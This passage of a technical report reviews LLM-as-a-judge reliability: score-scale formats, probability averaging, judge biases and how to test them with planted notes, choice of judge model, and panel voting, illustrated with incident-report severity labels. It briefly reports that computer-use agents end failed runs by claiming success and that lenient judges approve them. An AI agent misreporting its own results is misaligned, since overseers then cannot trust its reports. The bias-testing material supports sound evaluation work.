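Li, Dou and colleagues tested whether scores change when the prompt lists the highest point first or uses letters for the points, though neither affects the scale's meaning. Their starting prompt listed the descriptions from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of 2,780 scores changed under four variations.

| Judge | Listed from 5 to 1 | Listed in random order | Letters, E to A | Roman numerals |
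|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| Mistral Small | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% |

Most of the changes were by one point. Some would have happened anyway, because models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. The study didn't measure how often this happens, but *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did, with newer judges on the same benchmark. Rerunning the same prompt changed between 3% (Gemma-4-31B) and 19% (GPT-5-mini) of the scores.

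Kim and colleagues then reversed the meaning of the numbers, so that a prompt with "5 = Excellent" became one with "1 = Excellent". A judge that follows the descriptions should also reverse its numbers. The researchers converted the reversed scores back to the original scale, counted how many matched, and subtracted this share from the share that matched in a plain rerun:

```
effect of reversal = agreement on rerun - agreement after reversal

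Gemma-4-31B:    97.7% - 80.8% = 16.9 points
GPT-5.4:        86.2% - 81.9% =  4.3 points
```

These figures are for summaries. Reversing the scale affected Gemma about four times as much as the other judge, but without the rerun the two would look almost equally reliable. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations, and in 30 of them by more than two points. So the numbers have some influence even when every point has a description. Judges have presumably seen many more scales on which a high number is good than scales on which it is bad.

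For most judges, reversal had the smallest effect when they had to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source, which resembles checking a severity score against quotations. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that having a text to check against keeps the judge closer to the descriptions. GPT-5.4 was an exception, as reversal affected its consistency scores the most.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as letters or a list that starts with the highest point, but their results only weakly support this advice. Depending on the judge, the variations raised or lowered the correlation with human scores, usually by 0.03 or less. They also advise against random order, although it gave GPT-4o its highest correlation on the 2,780 answers (0.595, compared with 0.567 for the ordinary list).

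Averaging scores over several versions of the scale has more support. Kim and colleagues averaged each ordinary score with the converted score from the reversed scale, and agreement with human ratings rose in 13 of 14 combinations. The gains were small, and some of the improvement may come from averaging any two runs, because the comparison was with a single run. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, shuffled the list of points instead. Judges chose points at certain positions in the list more often, and averaging over a few random orders reduced the resulting error for most models. Agreement with human ratings improved mainly for the models with a strong position bias. The order of the criteria also mattered when one prompt asked for scores on several, which is a reason to give each criterion its own call.

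For the incident reports, ordinary digits in ascending order are a reasonable choice because the human raters will find them easy to use. The team can run the calibration set twice with the same prompt and once with the scale listed in reverse order. If reversing the order changes many more scores than rerunning the same prompt did, averaging the scores from both orders may be worth a second call for each record.

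### Averaging over the probabilities of the scores

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Before it writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A judge that prints a 3 may therefore have been nearly certain, or may have given a 4 almost as much weight. Some systems make these probabilities available, and a program can use them to calculate an average score:

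```
average score = sum of (score x probability of that score)
```

Suppose a judge scores the severity of two incidents with these probabilities:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | Printed score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident A | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.70 |
| Incident B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 3 | 3.30 |

Both incidents get a 3, but the average is between 2 and 3 for one and between 3 and 4 for the other. Using the averages breaks ties and recovers some of the detail lost when scores bunch together.

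G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading generated text, made this kind of averaging popular with LLM judges. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so G-Eval estimated them by asking for each score 20 times. This still works for models whose probabilities aren't available, but it multiplies the cost. More recent work has tried to correct for a model's tendency to give certain numbers regardless of the text. Kim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn that estimated this tendency by having models generate random numbers.

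Averaging has drawbacks for codebook labels. If a judge is evenly split between 2 and 4, the average is 3, even though the judge gave that score no weight. Averaging also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, but the codebook's definitions may not be evenly spaced. On a ten-point scale, some models write "10" as two tokens, so a program that reads only the first token would record a 1.

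The specimen prompt asks for the reason before the verdict. Once the judge has written a reason that clearly points to a 3, it will usually put nearly all the probability on 3, so the average adds little.

The printed score should therefore remain the label. The average can help decide which records people read first, and it can supply the graded support score that the threshold method in the previous section needs. With only two verdicts, the probability of "supported" can serve as that support score.

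### A four-point scale for evidence support

The scale below could replace the yes-or-no verdict in the specimen prompt. It grades support by how many severity scores are consistent with the quotations, so the judge counts scores instead of estimating how convincing the quotations are. For simplicity, it covers only injuries. It assumes the codebook defines 1 as nobody hurt, 2 as an injury that needs no medical treatment and 5 as a death, with 3 and 4 defined as in the first section.

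```
List every severity score that the quotations fit.
Count only injuries that the quotations state. Then choose:

0  No evidence: the quotations do not show whether anyone was hurt.
1  Weak: the quotations fit the given score and at least two others.
2  Partial: the quotations fit the given score and exactly one other.
3  Full: the quotations fit the given score and no other.

The second model should answer `contradicted` instead of a number when the quotations rule out the given score, and `cannot_tell` when the quotations contradict each other or the codebook does not cover the case.

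Borderline cases:
- A collision is not an injury.
- An examination is not treatment.
- A prediction is not an outcome.
- A return to full duties rules out a lasting disability.
- If you still hesitate between two points, choose the lower one.
```

Only a 3 counts as supported, so the word keeps its earlier meaning. A record scored 2 goes back to the first model for a better quotation, because a model has often read more evidence than it quotes. A person looks at all other records. The program can also work out the support score from the judge's list of scores, and then the judge's habits with numbers on that scale no longer matter.

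Each of these cases lies close to a boundary:

| Given severity | Quotation | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "The robot's arm hit her at full speed." | 0 | States a collision but no injury |
| 3 | "Doctors examined her injured arm." | 1 | Fits a 2, a 3 or a 4, because an examination isn't treatment |
| 4 | The two shuttle quotations: a broken hip, and a warning that he might never walk unaided | 2 | Fits a 3 or a 4, because the disability is only a prediction |
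| 3 | "Doctors set her wrist, and she returned to full duties six weeks later." | 3 | The treatment rules out a 2, and the recovery rules out a 4 |
| 4 | The same quotation about the wrist | contradicted | The recovery rules out a 4 |

Before using the scale, the team should have two people and the judge independently score a few dozen cases. If the two people disagree, the descriptions of the scale's points need rewriting. If they agree with each other but not with the judge, adding a rule for the kind of case the judge scored differently may help. If the judge still can't separate a 1 from a 2 the way people do, the team should merge the two points.

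## Biases of judge models and how to test for them

A scale with clear descriptions gives the judge and the human raters the same standard, but the judge may still apply it unevenly. It may approve too much, or react to features unrelated to the evidence, such as who wrote the record. A team can test for most of these biases by changing one feature that shouldn't matter, counting the verdicts that change, and subtracting the number that change when the judge gets the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call this difference the excess.

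### Leniency

Leniency matters most for a judge that checks single labels, because it determines how many bad labels get through. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured leniency on feedback for beginner programmers. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then each model judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback.

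If only 1,048 of the 2,000 scores in the running example were supported, a judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would approve 1,006 of them and 714 of the 952 unsupported ones, for a total of 1,720 approvals.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity (53.5%) but the lowest sensitivity (83.8%). If 1,800 of the 2,000 scores were supported, it would correctly flag 107 of the 200 unsupported ones and wrongly reject about 290 supported ones.

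The simpler of two remedies that Jain and colleagues tried is a veto, which counts feedback as invalid if at least four of the fourteen judges reject it. After they repaired most of the unreadable verdicts, the veto's estimate of the share of valid feedback was off by at most 2.8 percentage points for any of the six models. A simple majority was off by up to 4.8 points, and the worst single judge by 17.6.

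The veto still caught only 31% of the invalid feedback. Its totals were nearly right because the valid feedback it rejected roughly offset the invalid feedback it approved, and that balance depends on what share of the feedback is valid. If 1,600 of 2,000 severity scores were supported, a veto with the same error rates would count about 1,800 as supported. Better voting rules can't fix this entirely, because more than a quarter of the invalid feedback was approved by all fourteen judges.

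The other remedy estimates the judges' error rates and corrects for them. It starts from this equation:

```
share approved = share valid x sensitivity
               + share invalid x (1 - specificity)
```

Each combination of a writing model and a judge gives one such equation, for 196 in total. The equations contain 42 unknowns: the share of valid feedback for each of the fourteen writers, and the sensitivity and specificity of each of the fourteen judges. A program searches for the values that fit best, and the human labels keep the judges' rates realistic. Without human labels, the estimates were up to 15.8 points off, because good feedback and lenient judges both produce high approval rates. Labels for one writing model made the method about as accurate as the veto, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points.

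The regression's 1.2 and the veto's 2.8 aren't quite comparable. Calibrating on five models leaves only one for testing, so the 1.2 is an average of six single errors, while the 2.8 is the largest of six. On the other hand, the researchers chose the veto's threshold of four using the same labels they tested it on. The regression also assumes that a judge is equally strict with every model's feedback, which isn't true if the judge shows self-preference.

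The judges in this study date from 2024 to mid-2025. Newer judges do better, but many are still lenient. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges. The judges tended to approve failed runs that ended with the agent claiming success.

Some judges are too strict instead. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku tended to be too strict in *OSReward*, and GPT-4o approved fewer than half of the supported claims in Goo and colleagues' test. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes "systematic overcorrection" by models that check code against requirements. A team therefore can't assume it knows whether its judge is too lenient or too strict.

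Worked examples in the prompt can reduce leniency. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), where judges checked edits to charts, four examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's specificity from 64% to 84% and GPT-5.2's from 70% to 83%. Three weaker judges gained little or nothing. But the examples need a balance of verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a set of mostly approvals pushed a judge's approval rate 20 to 30 points above the human rate on two collections of questions about videos. A set of mostly rejections had no matching effect.

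A builder can test for leniency by planting errors. The builder takes 100 records that both people and the judge marked as supported, and raises each score by one without changing the quotations. The judge should now reject all of them. The builder counts the approvals that remain and subtracts the number of verdicts that change when the same input is repeated. If 30 approvals remain and repetition changes 5 verdicts, the judge has missed about 25 planted errors. Real errors may be harder to spot, so the result is probably closer to a best case than to the judge's true specificity.

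### Self-preference

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) traces the best-known evidence for self-preference to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who reported in 2024 that models comparing news summaries favoured their own. They also reported that models with a stronger preference were better at recognising their own text. But a model that writes better summaries should often choose its own, so later studies looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative.

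Roytburg and colleagues found that earlier methods of measuring self-preference were inadequate. A judge that got a question wrong will probably also struggle to recognise the right answer, so it may choose a wrong one no matter which model wrote it. Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the effect that the earlier methods had measured.

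| Judge and task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The average hides large differences between judges. On maths, the effect fell by almost 99% on average, but only because several judges ended up slightly preferring other models' wrong answers, which offset the 20-point effect that remained for Qwen2.5-72B. That 20-point figure is uncertain because Qwen2.5-72B got only 20 of the maths questions wrong. All the judges were also fairly old by 2026.

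In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied yes-or-no verdicts, which are closer to a check for support. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 coding problems, then judged whether each program would pass each of its tests. For each judge, the researchers calculated the share of failed tests that the judge wrongly marked as passed. They then divided the share for the judge's own programs by the share for programs from unrelated models.

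Most of the ratios were above 1. GPT-5's was 20, gpt-oss-120B's was 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8, while two judges' ratios were slightly below 1. The ratio of 20 overstates GPT-5's bias, because 97% of its verdicts were right and it rarely marked a failed test as passed when judging another model's program. On a benchmark of simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the twelve ratios were clearly above 1. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general strictness would predict.

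Pombal and colleagues checked whether the models that program best make errors that are harder to spot. When they compared only problems of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in every group but the easiest. But they measured difficulty by how often all twelve judges were wrong. That measure, unlike Roytburg and colleagues' control, doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have missed the same bug in a program it hadn't written. A model that overlooks a special case when it writes a program may well overlook it again when it judges the program, which would raise the ratio without any favouritism.

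Under either explanation, a judge checking labels lets through more of the first model's errors when the two are the same model. Hiding the first model's name doesn't solve this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers preferred their own answers even when the models' names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced the effect by about 8%.

Names alone can still bias a judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of labels separately from that of content. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a shared list of 200 one-sentence story elements, then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. Since no model had written any of the text, the judges couldn't recognise their own style.

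Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 lower. Most of these differences reflected the quality of the selections. After the researchers adjusted for quality and for each judge's strictness, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges but let the effect differ between them also found no significant self-preference.

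The researchers then described selections of similar quality to the judges as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label produced scores 0.43 points higher than the other label, regardless of who had made the selection. Compared with unlabelled scores, six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. In a second experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores, so whether the label raises or lowers a score can depend on the question.

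These studies suggest that older self-preference figures greatly overstate favouritism. They also suggest that some judges are less likely to notice their own model's errors, and that telling a judge who wrote something can shift its score even when the information is false. The specimen prompt already leaves out the author. A team that uses the same model in both roles should measure specificity on that model's own errors, because a published average is a poor guide to how its own judge behaves.

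To test for self-preference, a tester can have a model from another family score the same incident reports as the first model, then select the reports for which both models gave the same score and people judged both records unsupported. If the judge is the same model as the first model, self-preference is the difference between its approval rates for its own records and for the other model's. The tester can also count the pairs of records that received different verdicts and subtract the number of verdicts that change when the judge sees the same record again. Testing the effect of authorship labels takes less work, since the tester only has to send each record once with "You assigned this score" and once with "Another model assigned this score".

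### Length, authority, majority opinion and distraction

Lukassen and colleagues gave the same tests to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a question. The researchers then padded one answer, gave it an invented citation, rewrote it in an emotional tone, or added a note to the prompt. One note claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, and another mentioned something irrelevant, such as an assistant's love of pasta.

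| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Irrelevant note about either answer | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 |
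| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Answers in the opposite order | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |

The numbers are excesses per 100 verdicts. The 2026 judges were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5.

The order of the answers barely affects the 2026 judges, and a claim that most people prefer one answer sways them only slightly. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with padding or a citation, but the 2026 judges penalized them. A test that pads only the worse answer would miss this bias, because penalizing padding then leads to the correct choice. When the better answer was padded, the 2026 judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. When an invented citation was added to the better answer, it fell from 67% to 31%.

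Some of these reactions may be reasonable. The citations were fake and sometimes implausible, so they may have deserved distrust. The emotional rewrites may also have made answers less clear, and a fearful explanation of a maths problem is arguably a worse one. The padding result is less open to this objection, though a reader might also prefer the shorter of two good answers.

The direction and size of length bias also differ between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Llama judge preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that meaningless padding affected both a very small Qwen3 model and much stronger MiniMax models, but the effect on the Qwen3 model was about four times as large.

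None of these results came from checking a severity score against quotations. Many of the paired answers were close in quality, which makes a judge's verdict easier to change. Lukassen and colleagues showed this for another kind of judge, which returns a probability instead of text. In most of their tests, about 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Among incident reports, verdicts are probably most likely to change for records near a boundary in the codebook.

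### What changes when the judge sees one record

A judge that evaluates one record at a time can't favor an answer because it comes first. But it also has no second answer for comparison, so its verdict depends on its own threshold. A lenient judge therefore raises the approval rate, whereas in a paired comparison its leniency does little harm because it still has to pick a winner.

Order can still matter inside the prompt. The judge may give more weight to the first quotation than to the last, or favor the verdict that the instructions define first. Similarly, the order of points on a scale can change scores. If one call contains several records, a shocking one may make the next look mild. Sending one record per call prevents this.

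The other changes also apply here, but the kind of harm they do depends on the record. A feature that biases the judge toward approval can get an unsupported score approved, while one that biases it toward rejection can get a supported score rejected. A test therefore needs both records with supported scores and records with unsupported ones.

Published tests offer several ways to alter a single text. *BabelJudge* (2026) repeats sentences to make a text longer without adding information. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) appends a note about what earlier reviewers thought and leaves the text itself untouched. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds fabricated citations or professional formatting to wrong answers. For incident reports, these changes would be suitable:

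| Bias | Change to the record or prompt |
|---|---|
| Length | Repeat one sentence of a quotation |
| Authority | Add "A professor of safety engineering approved this score." |
| Majority opinion | Add "90% of reviewers accepted this score." |
| Distraction | Add "The first model also scores reports about shipping." |
| Tone | Replace "the crash" with "the horrifying crash" |
| Order | Reverse the quotations |

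The specimen prompt instructs the judge to use only the quotations as evidence, so none of these changes should affect the verdict, even though a professor's approval might be relevant to a person trying to find out the truth.

### A worked test for majority opinion

Suppose a team takes 200 records that people have labelled, 100 as supported and 100 as unsupported. It sends each record to the judge twice with the ordinary prompt and once with the note about the 90%. The numbers are invented.

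| | Supported records | Unsupported records |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, first run | 92 | 40 |
| Approved, same prompt again | 91 | 41 |
| Approved, with the note | 95 | 61 |
| Verdicts changed by repetition | 5 | 7 |
| Verdicts changed with the note | 5 | 27 |
| Excess | 0 | 20 |

The builder has to compare verdicts record by record, because opposite changes cancel out in the totals. Among the unsupported records, repetition changed seven verdicts. Three approvals became rejections and four rejections became approvals, so the number of approvals rose only from 40 to 41. With the note, 24 rejections became approvals and three approvals became rejections.

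Without the repeated run, the team would attribute all 32 changes to the note, although chance alone would produce about 12. The other 20 all come from the unsupported records, where the judge's specificity drops from 60% to 39%. Sensitivity hardly changes, so a test on supported records alone would have found no bias.

The excess slightly understates the effect, because chance can reverse a change that the note has caused. If the note changes a share *q* of verdicts, chance changes a share *r*, and the two are independent, then:

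```
changed with the note = q(1 - r) + r(1 - q)
changed by repetition = r
excess                = q(1 - 2r)
```

With an excess of 0.20 and *r* = 0.07, *q* is about 0.23. The correction is small for a consistent judge. Lukassen and colleagues prefer the plain excess because chance and the note may both affect the same close calls. On questions from real users, the judges in their 2026 work repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts.

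With a sample of 100 unsupported records, the 95% interval around the 20 runs from roughly 10 to 30. Lukassen and colleagues report a bias only when the whole interval lies above 5, as it does here. This rule is useful because a very consistent judge can show a statistically significant excess that is too small to matter.

The team should also run a neutral note, such as "The reviewers work in two offices." If it changes as many verdicts as the note about the 90%, the judge is reacting to any added sentence and not to the majority. Lukassen and colleagues used such a control when they added notes about an assistant's identity, such as one saying it was a refugee. In the 2026 judges, these notes changed no more verdicts than the control, which called the assistant a software engineer.

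If a note or an author label affects the judge's verdicts, the team can usually delete it from the prompt. Editing a long or emotional quotation would change the evidence, so the calibration set should contain enough records with such quotations to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on them separately.

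## Choosing a judge model, and one judge or several

Judge models differ in leniency and in what influences their verdicts, so the choice of judge affects how many unsupported scores it accepts. A builder has to decide how capable the judge must be, whether it should come from a different model family than the first model, and whether several judges should vote.

### How capable the judge must be

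A cheap model can check citations about as well as an expensive one. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) took a long document covering 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its cited claims, such as calling a Taylor series a finite sum. Eight judge models then decided, for each of 624 claims, whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. According to the reference labels, 79% of the sources were relevant but only 18% supported their claims.

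| Judge | Relative cost | F1, relevance | F1, support | Sensitivity, support | Specificity, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 53% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 81% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 67% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 82% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 55% | 98% |
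| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 63% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 68% | 97% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published F1 scores, kappas and share of supported claims. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest F1 on support, but the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlap.

F1 is a poor basis for choosing a judge. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini have almost the same F1 for judging support, but GPT-OSS-120B rejected nearly half of the supported claims, while GPT-5.4-mini approved 14% of the unsupported ones. If 1,800 of the 2,000 severity scores were supported and these rates carried over, GPT-OSS-120B would approve about 960 scores and GPT-5.4-mini about 1,500.

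The reference labels are a weakness of this benchmark. A council of six models proposed them, and a human reviewer then checked every decision and settled the 378 on which the council had split. Two council members also had the highest F1 as judges, GPT-5-mini on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap doesn't drive their findings, and point to the 378 settled cases as a separate test. On those cases, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 on support, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.78. The reviewer may also have been too ready to confirm the 870 unanimous labels. Still, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wasn't on the council, and it did well on support at less than twice the cost of the cheapest judge.

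Other comparisons also found that a judge's price and size predict little about its accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* replaced each of three low-priced judges with a more expensive model from the same vendor, on nine sets of items with human labels. The 27 changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 7.5, with a median gain of half a point. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the largest of three Qwen models performed best on one dataset and worst on another.

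A judge model can be too small to be reliable, though. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested judges on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs of answers. Qwen3-1.7B picked the better answer 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The 4-billion-parameter version reached 62%, and the 32-billion one only 68%. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest model's verdicts. The much stronger MiniMax models were less biased by order, but swapping still changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts.

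Harder checks probably need a stronger judge. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on finding faults in the work of AI research agents. Small open-weight models mostly did poorly, and the best overall scores were 46% for faults in reasoning and 55% for faults in tool use. Comparing two quotations with a codebook entry is a narrower task, so a builder can reasonably start with a cheap judge, but searching a whole incident report for contrary evidence may justify a more expensive one.

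### A judge from another model family

Self-preference is one reason to choose a judge from a different family than the first model. Another is to reduce the errors the two models share, but changing the family reduces these less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the analysis of more than 350 models mentioned earlier. On the leaderboard where two wrong models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to that rate, compared with about 7 on a second leaderboard. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

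*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges err on exactly the same items. Pairs from the same model family averaged about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Shared errors matter even with a single judge, because a judge tends to approve a wrong label it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. The builder therefore needs to know how well each candidate catches the first model's errors, and its vendor is only a rough guide to that.

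### Three judges with independent and shared errors

Suppose that each of three judges wrongly approves 40 of the 200 unsupported severity scores, or 20%. If their errors are independent, a majority vote approves an unsupported score with this probability:

```
exactly two judges wrong:  3 x 0.2 x 0.2 x 0.8 = 0.096
all three judges wrong:    0.2 x 0.2 x 0.2     = 0.008
majority wrong:            0.096 + 0.008       = 0.104
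```

The vote therefore approves about 21 unsupported scores instead of 40, and all three judges are wrong together on only about two.

Now suppose that 25 of the 200 scores fool every judge, perhaps because their quotations present a predicted disability as if it were certain. Each judge still approves 40 in total, so it makes 15 more errors among the other 175, and these are independent:

```
error rate on the other 175:  15 / 175 = 0.086
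majority wrong on those:      175 x (3 x 0.086 x 0.086 x 0.914 + 0.086^3) = 4
majority wrong in total:      25 + 4 = 29
```

Voting can remove an error only when most of the judges don't make it, so the vote now approves 29 unsupported scores even though no judge has become less accurate. All three judges are now wrong together on 25 scores instead of two.

The error correlation of 0.57 in this example is realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

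Both Kohli and Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

```
effective votes = n / (1 + (n - 1) x r)

n  number of judges
r  average correlation between their errors
```

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as 1.4 independent votes. Kohli's nine judges, with a correlation of 0.39, count as 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. If a team treats three verdicts on each of 2,000 records as 6,000 independent observations, its confidence intervals will be too narrow.

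The formula doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. In an artificial test by Hossain and colleagues, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 while the majority became less reliable, because the errors were concentrated in one group of judges.

### What panels gain in practice

Kohli's judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking whether evidence supports a claim. On one dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, its best member 71.8% and its average member about 67.5%. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely improved the panel's accuracy.

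Some studies recommend using a panel of judges. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, a majority vote agreed with human coders more than the average single model did, by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that three models generally agreed better with crowd workers than one did, and that five did slightly worse than three. A panel therefore protects a team from picking a poor judge when it can't tell which is best, though a team with human labels can often find a single judge that does as well as a panel.

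*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for panels. Agreement across models beat a single verifier on seven reasoning benchmarks, but that verifier had also written the candidate answers, so the result may reflect a weakness of self-review more than a benefit of panels.

Asking one judge several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the errors in repeated answers from the same model had correlations between 0.66 and 0.97. Combining five votes from Qwen3-1.7B gave the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 46% for a single vote. That model is a poor test case, since voting shouldn't help a judge that is usually wrong. But a formula that accounted for the correlation predicted the results of all the repeated votes to within 2 points. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

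Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% to 21%. Some of the judges were strict and others permissive, which limits overlap because wrongly rejecting and wrongly approving can't both happen on the same item. The overlap could still exceed chance. If two judges each err independently on 10% of items, both will be wrong on only about 5% of the items that at least one gets wrong.

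Mixing strong and weak judges may help more than mixing vendors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

### Agreement between models as proof

In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 judged whether cited evidence fully supported 160 claims. Kappa was 0.83 between the two models, but only about 0.47 between the models and the human labels. The models matched the human label 93% and 88% of the time on short factual claims, but 58% and 63% of the time on questions written by experts.

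A team without human labels would have seen only the 0.83 and might have taken it as proof that the verdicts were right. The models may have been wrong, but the human raters may also have made mistakes, or the models may have applied a stricter definition of "fully supports" than the raters did. The models could agree with each other in any of these cases, so their agreement can't establish that a label is correct.

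*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found the same pattern in tutoring transcripts. Three models agreed more with one another (kappa 0.76 to 0.78) than with labels that two people had settled on together (0.52 to 0.60). The models' majority vote had a kappa of 0.57 with the human labels, no better than the best single model.

*From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) presents 96% agreement between two judges as evidence that its results are robust, but the judges matched human verdicts only 85% and 86% of the time. If all the verdicts were yes or no, the judges were wrong together on about 12.5% of the items, compared with about 2% if their errors had been independent. Swapping one judge for the other would therefore leave most of the errors in place.

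### Majority vote, veto or escalation

A panel can combine its verdicts in several ways. Under a veto, a minority of judges can reject a score, so one judge is enough in a panel of three. Under escalation, unanimous verdicts stand and a person decides the rest. The table extends the three-judge example, assuming that each judge wrongly rejects 90 of the 1,800 supported scores and that the person is always right. In the columns for shared errors, all three judges share 50 of their 90 wrong rejections.

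| Rule | Unsupported approved: independent errors | Unsupported approved: shared errors | Supported rejected: independent errors | Supported rejected: shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Majority vote | 21 | 29 | 13 | 53 |
| Veto by one judge | 2 | 25 | 257 | 167 |
| Escalation | 2 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

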